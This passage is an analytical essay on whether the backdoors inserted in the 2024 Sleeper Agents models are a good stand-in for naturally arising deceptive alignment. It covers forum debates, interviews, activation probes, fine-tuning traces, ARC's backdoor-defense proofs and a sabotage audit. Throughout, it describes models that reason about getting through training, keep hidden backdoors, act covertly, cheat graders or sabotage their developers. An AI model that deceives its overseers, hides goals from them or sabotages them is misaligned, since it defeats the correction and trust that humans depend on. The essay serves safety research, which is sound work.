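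Some researchers thought the study also bore indirectly on the first premise, and they debated this in the January 2024 LessWrong discussion of *Sleeper Agents*. A commenter, habryka, argued that if researchers can easily teach a model to deceive, deception can't be very unnatural for it. Another, TurnTrout, replied that this reasoning proves too much, because researchers can also easily train a network to fit its training data and generalize badly, yet networks trained in the ordinary way generalize well.

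Habryka replied that the ease of teaching is still informative. If a language model learned a video game from fine-tuning that used less than 0.1 percent of the computation spent on pretraining, we would conclude that the game was a small step from what the model could already do. The same effort, he wrote, would fail to teach it to control a robot. This is a fair point about what a model can learn. But ordinary training doesn't turn language models into video game players, even if they could easily learn to play, and the first premise holds only if something in training pushes a model toward deception.

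Hubinger accepted in the thread that models might never become deceptive, and called this a fine objection to the paper. He added that the objection depends entirely on inductive bias, the tendency of training to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post on the study, illustrates this with a puzzle from philosophy. Suppose that "grue" things are green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen so far fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well, and people choose the first because it is simpler. The 2024 models in effect started out believing that grass is grue, whereas the first premise requires ordinary training to produce that belief. According to the post, the AI systems observed so far mostly choose the simpler belief.

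According to the counting argument, training is more likely to produce a deceptive goal than an intended one, because many goals would lead a model to play along during training and only a few are the ones its developers intended. Nora Belrose objected in the thread that backdoors could be counted the same way. There are a vast number of ways for a network to do well on its training data and disastrously on some other input, yet ordinary training rarely produces them. Her objection weakens the counting argument but doesn't show that deception is unlikely. The misaligned recipe models and the models that learned to cheat on coding tasks did pick up conditional misbehavior that nobody planted, but their training contained bad examples or rewarded cheating, and none of them needed a plan to outlast training.

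### What the 2024 models were taught

The second premise can hold even if an inserted backdoor differs from deceptive alignment in some respects. A mouse can stand in for a patient in a drug trial if the drug works through something the two have in common. Backdoors and deceptive alignment would have to share whatever makes a behavior hard to train away, and researchers know little about what that is. The Llama team looked for such factors, mostly without success.

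In the variant with a scratchpad, the model reasons about how to get through training, and Hubinger believes this reasoning causes it to misbehave later. He told AXRP that this causal link is the key thing the models share with deceptive alignment.

Filan wondered whether the models were only acting. An actor playing a chef will do something different if the script changes, but his motives are still an actor's. Hubinger basically agreed, since the model was still following an instruction at the top level. But he expected a naturally deceptive model to have a similar structure, starting with some more or less random motive and then reasoning that playing along in training would serve it. On this view, it matters little whether the motive at the top is an old instruction or something else.

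A model's motive for deceiving could affect how well safety training works, though. Helpfulness training rewards models for following instructions, so it might strengthen the motive that drives the 2024 models' deception. If a natural model's motive were something that safety training tends to weaken, its deception would be easier to remove than theirs. This is speculation, but such a difference could decide whether safety training works, and an experiment on instruction followers wouldn't reveal it.

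Filan also found some of the deceptive reasoning cartoonish. Hubinger replied that poor reasoning should, if anything, have made the behavior easier to remove, so a more competent deceiver might resist training better. His reply assumes that the reasoning made the behavior persist, but in the adversarial experiment the plain variant, which had learned no deceptive reasoning, kept its backdoor as well as the others did.

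In the forum discussion, Thane Ruthenis pointed out that the researchers had supplied the goal, the threat to it and the plan for protecting it, and had trained the plan directly into the model. A naturally deceptive model would have to work these out for itself, and training might remove the extra computation as waste. RogerDearnaley replied that language models learn from human writing how people hide their motives from those with power over them, so a deceptive model might need only a small mechanism that uses habits it already has. Ruthenis answered that knowing how to deceive was never the part that took the most computation. The model would still have to recognize its situation, notice that its values differed from the ones its developers wanted, and figure out what an aligned model would have written.

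How much extra effort deception takes depends on how much of the work a model already does. The o3 checkpoints that reasoned about graders without being asked were already working to understand their situation, though not to protect a hidden goal. Deception would take such a model less extra effort than Ruthenis supposed.

### A date or a tag as the trigger

Belrose objected to the analogy mainly because of the trigger. According to the usual arguments for deceptive alignment, a model would pursue its goal in many situations, whenever it judged that it could succeed. The 2024 models, by contrast, responded to a year or a tag. Developers can give a false date during training, so a real schemer would have to pick up on subtle cues. She expected such a goal to have thousands or millions of contexts that activated it, and doubted that safety training would leave them all intact. The model would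 in effect have a huge collection of backdoors, which she thought would be much easier to find and remove.

Whether that follows depends on how the contexts are connected. Suppose a goal is active in 1,000 kinds of situation, and safety training has a 90 percent chance of removing it from each, independently. The goal would remain in about 100 of them, and there would be essentially no chance of removing it from all 1,000. Developers would easily discover the problem but find it hard to finish removing it. But if all 1,000 depend on one internal representation of the goal, training that weakens it in one situation weakens it everywhere. The Gemma experiment gives Belrose some support, because its trigger was a user's politics, which can show in many ways, and training on a few gun owners changed how the model treated conservatives in general. However, the model was small, and its backdoor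 may have been shallow.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the triggers were extremely simple. He thought a test in which the model had to work out when to misbehave might have shown that the models of the time were too weak to wait for an opportunity to misbehave in any interesting way. He expected more capable models to be able to do this.

Hubinger conceded that his models did not pursue a goal as generally as a natural schemer would. But he argued that larger size and training in deceptive reasoning had made the models more like natural schemers and the behavior harder to remove. If that trend continued, natural deception would be even harder to remove.

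This was the study's best evidence for the second premise, but later work has weakened it. Even at the time, SoerenMind, a co-author, noted that the study had compared models that reasoned about deception with models that did no reasoning, but not with models that reasoned about something else or just wrote "2023" repeatedly. Any text in the scratchpad might have had the same effect. Greenblatt put the chance that the benefit of reasoning would hold up across many settings at about 50 percent, and Hubinger called that reasonable. The Llama team later found that distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable and that larger models were not consistently more resistant. Its rebuild included no models with a visible scratchpad, so the evidence for that part of Hubinger's trend still comes from the 2024 models.

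### Marks that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually give a model organism its fault by training it on thousands of similar examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this leaves traces in the model's activations that broader training mostly does not. They compared 33 model organisms, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were made from. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others gave dangerous advice, had a hidden fondness for cats, or played a game of hinting at a secret word.

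Minder and colleagues ran each pair of models on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the models' middle-layer activations on the first five tokens. They found the words that this average difference made most likely. They also added a magnified copy of it to the altered model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments." With the magnified difference added, the model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

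They gave these clues to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the special training was about. With five queries to the models, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the clues did so for 39 percent, even with 50 queries.

The marks seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example has the same subject, so a model can lower its loss slightly by always favoring that subject. When the researchers replaced the activations behind this bias with the original model's, the altered models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left few marks or none. Adding one passage of ordinary text for every ten training examples made the marks much fainter, though in some models it also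 weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instill.

Minder and colleagues studied 33 models, none of which had a backdoor, and they did not apply safety training. Backdoor training usually includes ordinary examples without the trigger, which might weaken the marks that narrow training leaves, although Diff Mining did find whale words in a model with a whale backdoor. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may not be realistic proxies. Their results show that narrow and broad training affect a model differently, but not whether a narrowly trained behavior is easier or harder to remove.

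### The probe that caught the 2024 models

The artificial origin of a backdoor is a bigger problem for methods that examine a model's internals than for tests of its behavior. In their April 2024 follow-up note, researchers at Anthropic described one such method, a linear probe that predicts from a model's activations when it is about to misbehave.

To build the probe, the researchers gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activations point in that direction. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the bad behavior.

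The probe achieved an AUROC above 99 percent on the 2024 models. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt on which the model will misbehave higher than a randomly chosen prompt on which it won't. Even with an AUROC that high, a developer could get many false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the probe catches 99 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the rest, only about 9 percent of the flagged prompts will contain the trigger.

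Hubinger called the result suggestive but told AXRP that it doesn't imply the probe would work in practice, because his team had trained the deception into the models in an unnatural way. He said that exactly how a behavior arose matters when researchers examine a model's internals, and that the instruction-following starting point makes the findings hard to fully trust.

The 2024 models may have been especially easy for a probe to detect. Their training taught them two sharply different ways of behaving and, in the variants with reasoning, labeled one of them as a hidden and harmful plan. A model whose scheming arose naturally, and which thought its goal was good, might not represent its actions as dangerous. A probe built from the question of whether a model is doing something dangerous could then miss it.

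The probe worked on backdoored models, and safety training failed on them. Both results are evidence about naturally arising misaligned goals only if backdoors are good stand-ins for those goals, so anyone who rejects the analogy can't use either result as a reason to trust the probe or distrust safety training in the natural case.

### The analogy as a game

The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment is loose, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made a precise version of it that allows proofs. They treat a model as a function that answers every input with 0 or 1, and they study a game between an attacker and a defender:

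1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, which is the disagreement rate.
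4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can examine the function and run it on random inputs, then has to say which of the two it is.

In this game, the defender must decide at run time whether a particular input is a trigger, and random guessing wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser and others had shown in 2022 that an attacker can make a backdoored model that no efficient defender can tell from a clean one by inspecting the model alone.

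The main result uses the VC dimension of a class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For example, take the functions that answer 1 for numbers above some cutoff and 0 for numbers below it. Any single number can get either answer, depending on the cutoff. But no cutoff gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0, so the VC dimension is 1. A class with a higher VC dimension can fit arbitrary patterns on larger sets of inputs and takes more examples to learn. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

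Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with near certainty if and only if the disagreement rate is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). The defender runs the suspect function on a set of random inputs and trains a new function on the outputs, then repeats this many times with fresh inputs. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the input in question, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. This works because the trigger is rare, so most of the new functions are trained without it and learn what the suspect function normally does.

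Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the two functions disagree on one input in a million. In the proof, the defender trains each copy on about 200,000 inputs. About 82 percent of these training sets contain no input on which the functions differ, and a copy trained on correct answers gets a new input wrong at most 0.5 percent of the time on average. These copies outvote the contaminated ones, and the defender wins at least about 98.5 percent of the time. Larger training sets would make the copies more accurate but also more likely to learn the backdoor. If the functions disagree on one input in 10,000, the same calculation guarantees the defender nothing better than a guess.

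When the trigger is one in 1,000 inputs, the attacker can make the game hopeless for the defender. The attacker picks 1,000 equally likely inputs on which every combination of answers is possible, chooses the original answers by coin toss, and flips the answer on the trigger. The flipped list is also a list of random coin tosses, so the defender can't tell that an answer was changed.

### What the random trigger leaves out

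The trigger has to be random, because otherwise the defender could never do better than guess. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree on almost every input and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender could not then tell which function was the original. In deceptive alignment, however, the deceptive model's reasoning about whether it is in training distinguishes it from the other model. That reasoning is hard to express formally, so Christiano and colleagues used the random trigger as a much simpler substitute.

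ARC argues that the condition for a successful defense probably holds in deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model differed from an aligned one often enough to violate that condition, the difference would appear frequently in ordinary training, which would train the deception away. The argument assumes that developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

Even so, ARC doubts that the method of training copies would work on a deceptive model. It succeeds in the game because a randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to be among the inputs used to train the copies, but a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own careful reasoning about its situation. Training also produced the deceptive model, so if it tends to produce deception, the copies may be deceptive too and vote the same way as the model being tested. Other ways of pushing a model toward a more normal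 solution face a similar problem, since that pressure may favor deceptive reasoning.

In the game, the trigger also comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would be evidence that its inputs no longer come from that distribution.

### Defenders with limited computing power

The defender needs unlimited computing power to succeed. Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the functions are Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that a program can scramble other programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave the same.

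The attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to give every input an answer that looks like a coin toss, and scrambles the program. To insert the backdoor, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the trigger's right answer. The attacker puts this key into the program, writes in the wrong answer for the trigger, and scrambles the result.

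The proof uses a third program, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like the original, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart after scrambling. It differs from the backdoored program only in its answer on the trigger, and to someone who has only the punctured key, the right answer looks as random as the wrong one. So no efficient defender can distinguish the original from the backdoored program either. With 100-bit inputs, the original and backdoored programs disagree on about one input in 10³⁰, a rate at which a defender with unlimited computing power would almost certainly win.

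Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything this precise. ARC still takes the result as a warning, because trained networks are already very hard to understand, and a network could hide a trigger in a less formal way. In the proof, however, a defender with the secret key could easily tell the two programs apart. Developers who train a model themselves, unlike people who download a poisoned one, can watch the whole training process, and ARC suggests that this information might reveal deception that the finished model hides.

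For simpler functions, a defender can sometimes find the trigger by looking at how the function computes its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If two trees disagree on only a tiny fraction of inputs, at least one of them must apply many tests to the trigger before reaching an answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more tests. A defender can therefore evaluate the tree once on each input and flag any that needs unusually many tests. Finding comparable signs in a neural network is an unsolved problem, and Anthropic's probe was a rough attempt at it.

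### Which way the analogy errs

Inserted backdoors may differ from naturally arising misaligned goals in ways that make removal look harder or easier than it is. Filan suggested to Hubinger that real deceptive alignment might be stored differently in a model's parameters, in a way that safety training could correct much more easily. Hubinger said this was possible but thought it was hard to predict which way any particular difference would change the result.

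Backdoors differ from naturally arising misaligned goals in ways that could make them easier or harder to remove. Concentrated training on a narrow subject might leave a behavior more isolated, and so easier to remove, than one that developed alongside a model's other abilities. But the 2024 researchers trained their models until the models showed the bad behavior almost every time, and natural tendencies may be weaker. Anti-scheming training removed most of o3's covert actions, for example. However, o3 took those actions where the trainers could see them, and a model that was careful to misbehave only when nobody could correct it would show no misbehavior during training for the trainers to correct.

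Hubinger told AXRP that he most wanted to look next for models that become deceptive with less "spoon-feeding" from the researchers. Applying the same safety training to inserted backdoors and naturally arising misaligned goals would directly test which are easier to correct.

The direction of the error also matters to defenders. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained models to sabotage the company but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. The researchers concluded that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

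This inference also goes from inserted to natural misbehavior, but here a safeguard succeeded. It would mislead Anthropic if inserted sabotage were easier to detect than sabotage that arose naturally. Narrow training leaves marks, so this is worth checking. The 2024 result, conversely, would mislead readers if inserted behavior were harder to remove than natural behavior.

### How much an existence proof supports

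Hubinger's main defense of the study, in the forum thread, was that it provided an existence proof that deception might be hard to remove. He wrote that he and his colleagues were not saying it necessarily would be. An existence proof can't give the probability that safety training will fail on any particular model.

He also made the stronger claim that people should assume by default that natural deception would be hard to remove. He wrote that his models were the closest analogy anyone had studied, so the burden of proof was on those who expected something different. TurnTrout disliked arguing over the burden of proof and pointed to fine-tuned behavior that had been easy to change. For example, fine-tuning on ten innocuous-looking examples had undone most of GPT-3.5's safety training.

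Later experiments have supported TurnTrout's position more than Hubinger's. The Llama rebuild showed that backdoors can survive safety training outside Anthropic's models too, but the outcomes varied too much with the training settings and the individual backdoor to support a strong default assumption either way.

TurnTrout also imagined researchers fine-tuning a model to be nice in certain situations, then finding that they couldn't stop it from being nice there without training on those situations. He doubted that people would conclude that alignment is stable once a model has it, and suspected that they were more willing to accept pessimistic results than optimistic ones. Hubinger replied that such a result would change his views substantially.

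Olli Järviniemi objected that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI system has to behave well in nearly all situations, while a few exceptions are enough to make it unsafe. That is right about the stakes, but both experiments would be evidence that training has trouble changing a behavior tied to a context it never includes. Järviniemi agreed after further discussion that the nice model would be evidence that alignment is stable.

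Rohin Shah narrowed the claim after another commenter suggested telling policymakers that if current systems were trying to deceive us, we couldn't train them to stop. Shah called this clearly false unless qualified. Many forms of deception, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), affect a model's behavior during training, so developers can train against them. The 2024 models, by contrast, behaved well throughout the SFT and RL that failed to change them. Hubinger agreed that the claim covered only deceptive alignment. It therefore depends on the part of the first premise about the model behaving well whenever it thinks it is being trained.

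TurnTrout's remaining complaint was that researchers already knew backdoors are hard to remove. Hubinger answered that they aren't always, since his smallest models lost theirs easily. Dan H, a commenter who said he had been urging more attention to backdoors since about 2019, replied that earlier work had already shown they often persist. He thought the study had attracted so much interest on the forum because it presented a familiar security problem as a story about AI turning on its makers. He thought it was very easy to argue that attackers might poison pretraining data, but harder to argue that backdoors would arise naturally.

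If Dan H was right that backdoors' persistence was already known, the study's new contribution was its link to deceptive alignment, through the scratchpads and the apparent effects of reasoning and size. The effects of size and distilled reasoning have received the least support from later experiments. A developer worried about poisoning doesn't need that link, because an inserted backdoor is exactly what an attacker would produce. The experiments on poisoned pretraining data have since strengthened Dan H's case.
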